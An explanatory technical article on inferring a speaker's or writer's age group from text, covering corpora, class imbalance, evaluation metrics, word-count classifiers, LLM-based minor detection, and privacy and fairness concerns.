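# Inferring a Speaker's Age Group from Text: Accuracy, Class Imbalance, Privacy and Fairness

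## What it means to infer age from text

Inferring age from text means estimating a person's age from the words they have spoken or typed. The text can be a phone call transcript, a blog, or a series of messages to a chatbot. Some systems estimate age in years, but most predict an age group, which is a range of ages treated as one class, such as 13 to 19.

Researchers choose age bands to suit their purpose or their data. Tang (2025), in *Aged to Perfection*, sorted speakers in transcripts of British conversation into five bands: 0 to 12, 13 to 19, 20 to 35, 36 to 55, and 56 or over. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, wanted to know when a dialogue system should apply protections for minors, so they needed only two bands, under 18 and 18 or over. Differing bands make results hard to compare, as Nguyen, Smith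 and Rosé (2011) pointed out in *Author Age Prediction from Text using Linear Regression*. One earlier team had split people at 40, another at 30, and others had used the bands 13–17, 23–27 and 33–42, which leave out everybody near a border. People near a border are the hard cases, since most of the errors that Tang's best classifier made were between neighbouring groups. Nguyen and colleagues predicted age in years instead. On blogs, phone conversations and posts from a breast cancer forum, their average error was between 4.1 and 6.8 years.

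### Text, voice, face and documents

A transcript keeps a speaker's words but loses their pitch and articulation. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) measured how this loss affects age estimates in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*. They gave language models either 30 seconds of audio or the transcript of the same 30 seconds, using classroom recordings of 250 American children aged roughly 8 to 11. From the transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Audio Preview each classed more than half of the children as over 13. From the audio, they did so 11.6% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Shorter transcripts gave worse results, with Gemini's average estimate rising from 11.3 years at 30 seconds to 16.2 years at six seconds. Newer models have surpassed both, so the exact rates will have changed, but a product that transcribes speech before passing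 it to a model still loses the acoustic cues.

Age verification calculates a person's age from a confirmed date of birth, usually on an identity document. Even an accurate estimate from language does not establish a date of birth. For example, the system of Zhang and colleagues labels a speaker "adult" when it finds too little evidence in a dialogue, and they point out that this label does not verify that the speaker is an adult.

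ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard on age assurance (the umbrella term for ways of establishing age), classifies judging age from a face, a voice or online behaviour as age "estimation". It reserves "inference" for conclusions from verified facts that imply an age indirectly, as a confirmed mortgage would imply an adult. Language researchers use "inference" more loosely, for any estimate from indirect signs, and most of their work would be estimation under the ISO/IEC definitions.

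### Why words carry age

Text reveals age partly through life stage, because what people talk about changes as their daily lives change. In Tang's transcripts, "mummy" and "chocolate" marked the children, "email" and "business" marked the adults from 36 to 55, and "church", "television" and "hospital" marked the oldest group. Nguyen and colleagues found that "school" pointed to younger authors and words about jobs to older ones, while "granddaughter" was among the strongest signs of an older author. These clues are useful but easy to misread, since teachers also talk about school. Zhang and colleagues therefore included many adults who sound like students, such as people preparing for professional examinations, and required their system to tie each clue to the speaker rather than to a child or parent the speaker mentions.

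Style also changes with age. In the phone conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, "well" was the best single predictor of an older speaker, and "like" was associated with younger speakers across all their data. Grammar alone, with the words themselves removed, gave a correlation with age of about 0.55 on blogs and phone calls, compared with roughly 0.7 for the full set of features.

How well age can be inferred from text depends heavily on the question and the amount of text. *SPARC* (2026), a benchmark built on speech transcripts, includes the task of deciding whether two speakers belong to the same age group. The best systems had equal error rates of about 0.44, where random guessing gives 0.5. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where wrong matches and wrong rejections are equally common. Tang's classifier, which used everything a speaker had said as one document,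 put 73% of speakers in the correct one of five age groups.

Differences in style between age groups can arise in two ways that look identical at any one time. People may change as they get older. Hejná and Jespersen (2022), in *Ageing well*, call this age-grading when each generation goes through the same change at the same stage of life. For example, teenagers may pick up a way of talking and drop it when they start work, as their parents did. Or each generation may keep for life the habits it formed when young. Sociolinguists have long relied on this second possibility in their "apparent time" method, which treats the speech of today's 20-year-olds as a forecast of how 40-year-olds will speak in 20 years, as Matsuda explains in *Constant Rate Hypothesis, Age-grading, and the Apparent Time Construct*. The method works only if adults' speech stays mostly stable. Bailey, Cukor-Avila and colleagues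 (2016), in *Vernacular Maintenance (or the Lack Thereof) and the Apparent Time Construct*, report that its only systematic test, in 1991, strongly supported it, but that it faces serious questions.

A corpus collected at one date cannot settle which explanation is right, and a little algebra shows why. Let *r* be how often a person uses some word, *A* the person's age, *B* the birth year and *T* the year of recording. Suppose each year of age changes the rate by *a*, and each later year of birth changes it by *c*. Leaving out a constant,

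*r* = *aA* + *cB*.

But *B* = *T* − *A*, so

*r* = (*a* − *c*)*A* + *cT*.

If all the recordings come from one year, *T* never varies, and the only measurable slope is *a* − *c*. Suppose 20-year-olds use "like" ten times per thousand words and 60-year-olds use it twice (the figures are made up), which gives a slope of −0.2 per year of age. Two explanations fit these data perfectly. People may use the word less as they age, in which case *a* is −0.2 and *c* is zero. Or each person's use may stay constant with age while later-born people use the word more, in which case *a* is zero and *c* is 0.2.

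The two accounts lead to different predictions only as time passes. Twenty years on, the same young speakers are 40. On the ageing account, they now use "like" six times per thousand words, and a classifier trained on the old corpus places them correctly. On the generational account, they still use it ten times, and the classifier still labels them as 20. The distinction matters to anyone who plans to run the same classifier for years, but not to someone who only wants a guess this month.

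Recordings from a second date help because *T* now varies. Linguists call this a real-time study. But a whole community, old and young alike, can also change its speech together. If that shift is *p* per year, the slope along *T* is *c* + *p*, and separating the two takes a further assumption. hellog's *apparent time and real time* (2014), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, points out that a habit every generation takes up and abandons can be mistaken for a one-off historical change, and vice versa.

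Collecting data over a short period limits how much the culture can change during collection, but the 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds in the data were still born forty years apart. This caution applies to Nguyen and colleagues, who thought their results were less exposed to generational effects because all their data dated from 2002 to 2011. It also applies to Tang, who describes change across the lifespan using conversations that the paper dates to 2012–2014.

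### Who does this, and who can get hurt

Sociolinguists were interested in age long before anyone inferred it automatically, because comparing age groups is their main way of studying how language changes. Advertisers want to know whom they are reaching, and forensic analysts use language to narrow down who might have written an anonymous message.

The newest users of age inference are companies looking for minors. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot Claude to be 18 or over, and in December 2025 it said it was developing a classifier for subtle conversational signs that a user might be younger. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Meta searches posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as school grades to find children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. It deactivates suspected accounts until the holder proves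 their age, according to *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026). Companies seldom rely on text alone. PBS reported in 2026 that Google uses viewing histories to tell adults from minors on YouTube, and that Instagram also considers a user's friends and login times.

Even a correct age estimate can do harm, because people who write under a pseudonym or have never mentioned their age may not want a company or a stranger to know it. Zhang and colleagues built their system to protect minors, but their ethics statement warns that inferring a sensitive attribute from indirect language creates privacy and misuse risks. They add that the system's output alone should not trigger a high-stakes action.

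A wrong estimate can also do harm. A false flag is an adult whom the system classes as a minor, who may lose features or have to hand over an identity document to get them back. A missed minor is a person under 18 whom the system classes as an adult, so the safeguards never switch on. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets a decision threshold, the score above which the system treats someone as a minor. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false flags but more missed minors.

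### Counting the errors

Researchers train a classifier on one set of labelled examples, the training set, and measure its performance on another, the test set. All of one person's text has to go into the same set, as Nguyen and colleagues ensured in their forum data. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising individuals instead of inferring their age.

Suppose the test set holds 200 people in three age groups. A table of true groups against predicted ones is a confusion matrix. These counts are invented:

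| True age group | Predicted under 18 | Predicted 18–39 | Predicted 40+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| 18–39 | 6 | 102 | 12 | 120 |
| 40+ | 2 | 18 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 16 | 132 | 52 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of people whom the classifier labeled correctly, here 8 + 102 + 40 out of 200, or 75%. It is hard to interpret without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of giving everyone the most common label. Labeling all 200 people "18–39" requires no analysis and would be right 60% of the time, so the classifier improves on the baseline by 15 percentage points.

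Estimates in years also need a baseline, and the natural one is guessing the same age for everyone. Stewart and colleagues had Gemini estimate the ages of 28 children between 5 and 10 from short recordings. Its average error was 1.5 years, while guessing seven for every child would have given an average error of 1.1 years.

Accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed across age groups. Precision is the share of predictions for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's real members that the classifier finds. For the under-18s in the table, precision is 8 out of 16, or 0.50, and recall is 8 out of 20, or 0.40. The other eight people in the "under 18" column are adults misclassified as minors, and the classifier missed the twelve children in the "18–39" column. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either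 one is low. It is 0.44 for the under-18s, 0.81 for the 18–39 group and 0.71 for those over 40.

Researchers commonly average these in two ways. Macro F1 counts each class equally and gives 0.66. Weighted F1 counts each class by its size and gives 0.74, which is higher because the classifier does well on the large middle group. The gap is a sign of class imbalance, where some age groups have far fewer examples than others. Researchers have several remedies for imbalance, including SMOTE, which generates synthetic training examples of the rare classes. If a paper reports a single "F1" without naming the average, readers can't tell how well the classifier did on the small groups.

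The base rate is the share of a population that belongs to a class, and it affects how precise a classifier is in real use. In the table, the base rate for minors is 10%. Suppose the same classifier runs on a service with 10,000 users, of whom 2% are minors, and treats each age group exactly as before. It finds 80 of the 200 minors, but it also flags about 4.4% of the 9,800 adults, or about 436 people. Its precision for minors falls from 50% to about 16% because the base rate is lower.

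A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 1,000 users a 70% chance of being under 18, about 700 of them should be. Calibration, like precision, depends on the share of minors in the population. Probabilities that were accurate when one person in ten was a minor are too high when one in fifty is. Published scores therefore apply to the mix of people the researchers tested. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 0.94 for minors, on a test set of 833 dialogues with minors and 832 with adults.

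## Choosing the text and training a word-count classifier

Training an age classifier requires text from many people and a reliable age for each of them, and few collections offer both. Research on English has often used the Spoken British National Corpus 2014 (Spoken BNC2014), the Fisher telephone transcripts and a large corpus of blogs. Each has quirks that carry over into any classifier trained on it.

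### Where the text and the ages come from

Tang's transcripts come from the Spoken BNC2014, a corpus described in *The Spoken BNC2014* (Love, Dembry and colleagues, 2017). Members of the public recorded informal conversations on their own phones between 2012 and 2016 (Tang's paper gives 2014 as the end date). They were paid £18 an hour, but only after submitting the details of everyone they had recorded. Each speaker supplied their own age.

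Fisher's organisers paired callers at random, gave each call a topic and recorded an age for almost every caller, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Jonathan Schler and three colleagues downloaded the blogs from blogger.com in August 2004. The bloggers reported their own ages, according to the corpus's download page, *The Blog Authorship Corpus*.

| | Spoken BNC2014 | Fisher | Blog corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
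| Text | Informal conversation | Phone calls on a set topic | Blog posts |
| Source of the age | Each speaker | The organisers' records | The blogger's profile |
| People | 668 | about 11,900 | 19,320 |
| Ages | 2 to 91 | the most even spread of the three | 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47 only |
| Average words per person | about 17,200 | about 3,400 | about 7,250 |
| Skew | over a third of speakers are 19–29 | mild | 85% of bloggers are under 28 |

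The averages conceal large differences in how much text each person contributes. In the first ten rows of speaker data in *Unbalanced distributions and their consequences* (2025), an analysis of the Spoken BNC2014, one person has 139,888 words and another has 533. The same analysis shows 247 speakers aged 19 to 29, 40 aged 11 to 18, and seven aged ten or under. Blog data is also uneven. In *Using Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks to Predict a Blogger's Age*, Moon and Liu found that the number of posts per blogger follows a power law, in which most people write few posts and a few people write very many.

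Love and colleagues knew their corpus would be uneven. They accepted whatever recordings arrived and advertised for missing groups when a gap became severe. They argue that a strict sampling plan would have taken much longer and might have produced only a tenth of the data. They also defined a smaller "core", with roughly equal numbers of words from each age group, for users who prefer balance to size.

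A correct age doesn't help if the transcriber attributed the words to the wrong person. Transcribers told voices apart by ear, and Love and colleagues found that they often failed in recordings with four or more speakers, which make up 23.5% of the total. On average, about 40% of the speaker identifications in those recordings are liable to be wrong. Love and colleagues advise anyone who needs accurate attribution to leave these recordings out. Such errors matter more for age than for many other questions, because at a family meal a child's words can end up under a parent's name. Tang's data include conversations with as many as 12 speakers.

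Self-reported ages can be false. In *Predicting Age and Gender in Online Social Networks* (2011), Peersman, Daelemans and Van Vaerenbergh used posts from Netlog, a Belgian social network whose profiles they could not check. They assumed that few ages were false and treated those as noise. That is optimistic for children. A child who wants an account has a reason to claim a higher age and little reason to claim a lower one, so the errors mostly run in one direction and do not cancel out.

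Nguyen and colleagues' third source was the breast cancer forum, where few users gave an age in their profile. For about 200 more people, they worked out a birth year from remarks in the posts, such as "I was diagnosed 2 years ago when I was just 38". These labels therefore come from the same text that the classifier uses as evidence. Because these people were selected for mentioning their age, they may be easier to classify than people who never mention it.

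None of these collections suits a company that wants to find minors among a chatbot's users. The Spoken BNC2014 has only 47 speakers aged 18 or under. The blog corpus has 8,240 teenagers, but no bloggers aged 18 to 22 to compare them with and none younger than 13. None of the text comes from people typing to a machine. The company would need text from its own service, with ages from a more reliable source than the sign-up form.

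### Drawing the age boundaries

Tang's five age groups have no gaps between them, so the classifier has to distinguish a 19-year-old from a 20-year-old. The blog corpus leaves out everyone aged 18 to 22 and 28 to 32, and without these borderline cases, scores on it overstate how well the method works. Nguyen and colleagues give 42 as the upper limit of the corpus's oldest group, while its download page lists 47.

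Peersman and colleagues measured how much an age gap between the groups helps. To catch adults posing as adolescents, they trained the same kind of classifier three times on posts from one site, with 10,000 posts per group. The posts averaged 12 tokens, counting words, emoticons and punctuation marks. The classifier separated under-16s from everyone aged 16 or over with 71.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 80.8% when the older group was 18 and over, and to 88.2% when it was 25 and over. Teenagers wrote about 88% of the posts on the site, so most of the "16 or over" group were presumably 16 to 19, and they write much like 15-year-olds. A service that has to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds has the same difficulty, because there is no age gap between its groups.

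The position of age boundaries also matters. Love and colleagues offer an age scheme with a break between 18 and 19, because 18 is the latest school-leaving age in the UK. Tang's teenage group runs from 13 to 19, so even a perfect version of that classifier could not distinguish under-18s from 18- and 19-year-olds.

Predicting age in years, as Nguyen and colleagues did, avoids the problem, since users can apply any cut-off afterwards. But average errors in years are easy to misread because they depend on how widely ages vary. Callers' ages varied more than bloggers', so Nguyen and colleagues' best model had a larger average error on phone calls (6.8 years) than on blogs (4.2 years), even though its predictions correlated slightly better with real age on the calls (0.74 against 0.70).

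Moon and Liu trained a neural network to predict the ages of bloggers in their twenties. Its average error was 1.3 years, but nearly all its predictions were close to 25, the group's mean age. If equal numbers of people were 23, 24, 25, 26 and 27, guessing 25 for everyone would give an average error of 1.2 years. Moon and Liu concluded that the model was not effective.

### Keeping each person on one side of the split

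The average blogger in the blog corpus wrote 35 posts. If a researcher puts a random 10% of all posts in the test set, the chance that a blogger with 35 posts has none there is 0.9 to the power of 35, or about 2.5%. Almost every such blogger would therefore appear in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could score higher by recognising individual bloggers.

Moon and Liu therefore split the corpus by blogger. Tang used one document per speaker, so no speaker could appear in both the training and test sets. Jansen, Sinclair and colleagues (2022), however, shuffled 67,282 separate utterances from the Spoken BNC2014 in *Detecting Age-Related Linguistic Patterns in Dialogue* and describe no step to keep a speaker's utterances together. Peersman and colleagues also chose their test posts at random, from a site where the average author had written about ten. The scores in both studies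 may partly reflect the classifier recognizing individuals it saw in training.

In the word list that Jansen and colleagues publish, the 15 strongest signs of a speaker aged 50 or over include "chinese", "building" and "shed". These words look more like topics from a few conversations than words typical of that age group.

Splitting by speaker still leaves a smaller leak between the training and test sets. Two friends who spend an hour discussing a kitchen extension use many of the same words, and they are often about the same age. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the shared subject helps the classifier guess the second friend's age. Liesenfeld, Parti and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting gender and age categories in English conversations*, considered controlling for the language of particular conversations and decided against it. Tang does not describe doing so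 either. The safest approach is to keep everyone from the same recording on the same side. This leaves less usable data, because some people appear in many recordings, which must then all go on the same side.

The same caution applies to choosing the vocabulary. Peersman and colleagues used only the training posts to pick the words most closely associated with age. If they had used all the posts, the test labels would have influenced which words the classifier could use.

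### Turning words into numbers

The simplest classifiers ignore word order and treat a person's text as a list of word counts. Raw counts are a poor guide to age, because common words such as "yeah" swamp everything else. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies each count by a rarity factor, which is larger for words that fewer people use. Tang took the classifiers from scikit-learn, a free programming library, and its default formula for the rarity factor is

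ln((1 + *N*) / (1 + *d*)) + 1,

where *N* is the number of people in the training data and *d* is the number of them who use the word.

Suppose the training data hold four people. All four say "yeah", two say "email" and one says "mummy". A child in the data says "yeah" six times and "mummy" three times. (The numbers are made up.)

| Word | People who use it | Rarity factor | Child's count | Count × factor | After scaling |
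|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeah | 4 | 1.00 | 6 | 6.00 | 0.72 |
| email | 2 | 1.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mummy | 1 | 1.92 | 3 | 5.75 | 0.69 |

The last step divides each product by the length of the list, √(6.00² + 0² + 5.75²) = 8.31. The child said "yeah" twice as often as "mummy", but the two words get almost the same value.

Scaling also stops talkative people from getting larger feature values than quiet ones. Someone who said ten times as much, using words in the same proportions, would get the same vector. But scaling can't make up for a small sample. The speaker with 533 words in the Spoken BNC2014 may never have used a word that hints at age.

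Tang kept at most 15,000 words and dropped any that appeared in fewer than three documents. With only four people, that rule would delete "mummy", but with several hundred it mainly removes names and unusual words that would help the classifier memorise individuals.

Tang also removed stop words, very common words that many programs discard as meaningless. Removing them is riskier when classifying age than when classifying topic. Nguyen and colleagues found "well" and "just" among their most useful words, and some stop-word lists include one or the other, so checking the list first is worthwhile.

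### The linear support vector machine

A linear classifier gives every word a coefficient, multiplies it by the word's TF-IDF value and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

Here the *x* values describe the person, the *w* values are the coefficients and *b* is a constant. A classifier that separates children from everyone else might have coefficients of 2.0 for "mummy", −1.5 for "email" and −0.2 for "yeah", and a constant of −0.5. The child in the example scores 2.0 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 0.72 − 0.5, or about 0.74. The score is above zero, so the classifier predicts "child".

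Many sets of coefficients would sort the training examples correctly. A support vector machine (SVM) prefers the one that leaves the widest empty strip between the two groups. In its standard form it minimises

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ × scoreᵢ),

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients, and *y*ᵢ is +1 if person *i* is a child and −1 otherwise. The sum charges a penalty for each training example that is on the wrong side or too close to the border. The child who scored 0.74 costs 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. If that speaker were really a teenager, the cost would be 1 + 0.74 = 1.74. An example on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size costs nothing. The first term keeps the coefficients small, which widens the strip, since its width is 2/‖*w*‖. The researcher sets *C* to decide how much a wider strip is worth in training errors.

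With five age groups, the usual method is to train five of these classifiers, each separating one group from all the others, and choose the group whose classifier gives the highest score. The score is not a probability but a measure of which side of the border a person falls on and how far from it.

Linear SVMs can work with fairly little data. When Peersman and colleagues cut their training material from 10,000 posts per group to 1,000, accuracy at separating under-16s from people of 25 and over fell only from 88.2% to 85.6%. On the harder task of separating under-16s from everyone else, it fell from 71.3% to 65.6%.

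### Tang's comparison of features

Tang compared four families of features to test whether a classifier needs anything beyond words. The text features are TF-IDF values. The lexical features measure vocabulary variety and average word length. The syntactic features cover utterance length, the mix of parts of speech and the share of function words (such as "the" and "of"). The discourse features cover hesitations, discourse markers and a formality score.

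Tang applied SMOTE to the smaller age groups, then trained five models on each family and on all four combined. The models were the linear SVM, logistic regression (another linear method), random forest and gradient boosting (which both combine many decision trees), and a small neural network.

| Features | Best accuracy | Best model | Linear SVM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.40 | three models tied | 0.40 |
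| Syntactic | 0.50 | random forest | 0.43 |
| Discourse | 0.62 | neural network | 0.59 |
| Text (TF-IDF) | 0.73 | linear SVM | 0.73 |
| All four together | 0.71 | linear SVM | 0.71 |

The lexical features were useless on their own. For logistic regression and the SVM, the reported precision and F1 exactly match those from labeling every speaker a young adult. The differences among the remaining models are substantial but rest on few people. Every accuracy in the paper corresponds to a whole number of speakers out of 106, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, the best lexical model classified 42 people correctly, the best syntactic model 53, the best discourse model 66 and the best text model 77.

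Adding the other feature families to the text features lowered the number of correct predictions from 77 to 75. A difference of two people is too small to show that the extra features did harm, but they clearly did not help. Tang attributes this to overlap between the families, which is plausible because TF-IDF already counts discourse markers such as "like". Overlap doesn't explain why the neural network dropped from 74 correct to 62 when it received all the features. A model with many parameters can easily fit noise when it is trained on only a few hundred speakers, and more features add more noise.

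The linear SVM came first only on the text features and on the full combination, so Tang overstates the result in describing it as consistently better than the other models across feature sets. With up to 15,000 features and probably a little over 400 training speakers, a straight boundary can separate almost any grouping of the training data, including a random one. The SVM's success is therefore weak evidence for Tang's conclusion that straight boundaries can largely separate the age groups. The result does support preferring simple models in practice when speakers are few.

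### Lasso regression and the move to a new community

Fourteen years before Tang, Nguyen and colleagues had used an equally simple linear formula to predict age in years. Their features were word frequencies, grammatical patterns, gender, and counts from LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories such as school, anger or work. They chose the coefficients with Lasso regression, which minimises

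Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² + λ Σ|*β*ⱼ|.

The first part sums the squared differences between actual ages *y* and predicted ages *ŷ*. The second adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for the size of each coefficient *β*.

This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, as a case with one feature shows. Scale the feature so that its squares add up to 1, and let *c* measure how strongly it is associated with age. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is *β*² − 2*cβ* + λ|*β*|. For positive *c*, the minimum is at *β* = *c* − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With λ = 2, a feature with *c* = 3 gets a coefficient of 2, while one with *c* = 0.8 gets zero. Lasso therefore leaves a list of features short enough for a person to read, whereas the SVM's squared penalty shrinks weak coefficients but seldom removes them.

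Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of age that hold across sources by training one joint model on blogs, phone calls and the cancer forum. Each feature had one copy shared by all three sources and a separate copy for each source, so a word in a blog post activated its shared copy and its blog copy. The model can put weight on the shared copy of "like" if the word suggests youth in all three sources, and on the phone copy of "retired" if that word is mainly useful in phone calls. Lasso kept 510 shared features from a starting list of 61,416 features.

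They then tested what the shared features could do alone. The figures are average errors in years.

| Model | Blogs | Phone calls | Cancer forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each source | 4.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Joint model | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Shared features only, not retrained | 5.3 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Shared features only, retrained on each source | 4.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Despite the error of 17.5 years, the shared features were informative about age on the forum, where the correlation between predicted and real age was 0.46 without retraining and 0.49 with it. The model put people in much the same order either way. The error was large because the estimates were far too low, and this was caused by the constant in the formula, which is the model's starting age before it considers any features. The constant was 22 years in a model trained only on blogs and 46 in one trained only on the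 forum. In the joint model it was 25, which was much too low for a forum full of older people.

Although the experiment is old, a company should expect the same kind of shift when it moves an age classifier to a product with an older or younger audience. A modest sample of users with known ages from the new product may correct most of the shift, because the classifier can still rank users by age.

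### Long transcripts and single turns

Tang's classifier used everything a speaker had said, but a live system may have only a few lines. Liesenfeld and colleagues tested both amounts of text with the Spoken BNC2014, comparing 49 speakers aged 18 or under with 56 aged 70 or over. A logistic regression classifier was right about 90% of the time from words alone when it had all of a person's utterances. It was right 67% of the time from a single turn, which averaged about eight words. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

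Liesenfeld and colleagues deliberately chose the two ends of the age range, so we shouldn't expect 90% when the middle is included. They also warn readers to take the figure "with a grain of salt" because the sample was almost too small for the task. Adding features such as laughter, pauses, overlaps and "mm" raised it to 92%, but the standard errors were over three points, so the gain could be chance.

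Jansen and colleagues classified single utterances from two-person conversations between speakers of the same age group, either 19 to 29 or 50 and over, using equal numbers of utterances from each group. A logistic regression on single words got 70.1% right, and adding two-word and three-word sequences raised this to 72.2%. BERT, a neural language model that takes account of context, got 72.9% after further training on this task. Two other neural networks, trained from scratch, did worse than both logistic regressions, at about 69%.

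That is a strong reason to try word counts first on short utterances. A 12-word utterance may contain little else for a larger model to use. The utterances that both of the best models got wrong averaged under six words. Many were just "yeah" or "mm", and both models tended to classify "yeah" as young regardless of the speaker's age. Jansen and colleagues found a much larger gap on blog posts, which contain more text, with BERT at 74.2% and word sequences at 62.5%.

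### Which cues are topic and which are style

A topic cue reflects what people are talking about, and a style cue reflects how they say it. A rough way to tell them apart is to consider whether the cue would persist if the subject changed. A teenager who stops discussing homework will stop saying "school" but will probably keep saying "like".

| Cue | Points towards | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
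| "like", "just" | younger people, across all three sources | Nguyen and colleagues | style |
| "cool", "massive", "wanna", swearing | 19–29 rather than 50+ | Jansen and colleagues | style |
| laughter | 18 or under rather than 70+ | Liesenfeld and colleagues | style |
| "yes", "wonderful", "right right" | 50+ rather than 19–29 | Jansen and colleagues | style |
| "oh right", "lovely" | 56+ | Tang | style |
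| "uni" | 19–29 rather than 50+ | Jansen and colleagues | topic |
| "retired", "grandchildren" | older people | Nguyen and colleagues | topic |
| "work", "need" | 36–55 | Tang | mixed |

Content words and style features seem to be about equally informative. Schler and colleagues, working on their own blog corpus, got 74% accuracy from content words, 72% from style features and 76.2% from both, according to Jansen and colleagues. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues also found in *Mining the Blogosphere* that both shift with bloggers' age. The phone calls are a useful check because the organisers set the topic. Nguyen and colleagues still got their highest correlation there, although the callers' wider age range would have helped.

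Style cues depend on the setting just as topic cues do, though they may seem more reliable. The word "well" was associated with older speakers in phone calls but weakly associated with younger writers in blogs. Similarly, "kids" suggested an older writer on a blog but a younger one on the cancer forum, presumably because most women on the forum were past the age of having small children.

Jansen and colleagues found "um" to be the strongest sign of a speaker in their twenties. Liesenfeld and colleagues counted "um", "er" and "erm" together and found that, as a group, they were typical of people over 70. Both can be true if older speakers say "erm" and younger ones say "um", and Jansen and colleagues' list for older speakers does include "so erm". But the pattern is visible only because the transcribers of the Spoken BNC2014 wrote down hesitations and spelled them by sound. A transcription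 service that removes hesitations would also remove this information about age.

Topic cues fail when the setting determines the topic, as on a homework-help service, where users of any age would write about school. Style cues can also fail, because people adapt their writing to the setting. Nguyen and colleagues quote a 19-year-old on the cancer forum who wrote fairly formally about surgery and a family history of cancer, and their model estimated an age of 35. The post contained the words "very young". A reader would give that phrase more weight than the rest of the post, but a word-count model can only add the phrase's small coefficient to the total.

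## Asking a large language model to estimate age

A large language model can estimate a person's age without being trained on labelled examples. The operator writes a prompt that lists the age groups and the evidence to look for, adds the conversation and asks for an answer. The model draws on what it learned from its general training text. Because it processes whole sentences, it can weigh a phrase like "very young" in a way that a word-count model cannot.

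A large language model can also use facts about the world to estimate age. In one example from *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 received only a user's names. Its output described the first name as one that became popular from the late 1990s and gave the user's age as 25 to 34.

The operator still needs text from people of known age to measure how often the model's answers are wrong.

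### Clues, traps and the wording of the prompt

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, includes a typical prompt, used with GPT-4o-mini to find Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. Strong clues are a stated age, a reference to middle or high school, or a parent who controls what the writer does. Homework, exams, classmates and bullying carry less weight. Slang and emotional tone are weak clues, and the model must not rely on them alone. The model should answer "teenager" if it finds one direct age clue, one very strong clue plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate clues that clearly fit teenage life. The researchers treated the result as a screening label because they had not verified anyone's age.

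Most mistakes with such clues come from assigning them to the wrong person or the wrong time of life. These messages are invented:

| Message | Tempting clue | Likely writer |
|---|---|---|
| "My daughter says her maths teacher hates her." | school, teacher | a parent |
| "I was suspended at 14 and it still bothers me." | school, a stated age | an adult looking back |
| "Write ten homework questions on fractions for my class." | homework | a teacher |
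| "I failed the accounting exam again and my parents are furious." | exam, parents | could be 17 or 27 |
| "Mum takes my phone at nine, so explain it quickly." | parental control | probably a minor |

A language model can work out whose homework it is, and a good prompt tells it to do so before weighing the clue.

A prompt should also allow the model to give no estimate. Yang and colleagues told GPT-5 to return "unknown", with a confidence below 0.5, when the evidence was weak. Without that option, a model may produce an age for almost any input. Stewart and colleagues found that a faulty software library had been sending Gemini unreadable data instead of children's recordings. Gemini still returned confident age estimates for 70 of 84 clips, and described children of 5 to 10 as having resonant adult voices.

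The form of the question matters as well. For the 30-second classroom transcripts, Stewart and colleagues asked three models both for an age and for a yes or no on whether the speaker was over 13. No child was, so every figure in this table should be zero:

| Model | Answered "yes" to "over 13" | Estimated 13 or older | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.7% | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
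| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 1.6% | 46.6% | 0.9% |

Treating a speaker as older only when both answers agree removes many of the errors but requires a second call to the model. The system would also misjudge more people who are over 13. Stewart and colleagues could not measure how many, because all their speakers were children.

A chatbot may adjust its answers to clues about age without being asked to estimate it, but not reliably. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models answer children, wording that implied a child was asking raised scores by 0.89 points over wording with no clue, and stating the child's age raised them by 1.67. This favours estimating age in a separate step and passing the result to the chatbot explicitly.

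### Detecting minors in synthetic dialogues

Zhang and colleagues built these precautions into a fixed procedure that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, and tested it on 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese. They generated 4,338 of the dialogues from anonymised requests for emotional support and 3,990 from the topics of 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations.

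The test was deliberately harder than the training. The speaker's stage of life is explicit in the 5,830 training dialogues and the 833 used for tuning. The 1,665 test dialogues come from different source material, and no speaker in them states an age or a school stage, so the system has to infer the stage of life from indirect clues.

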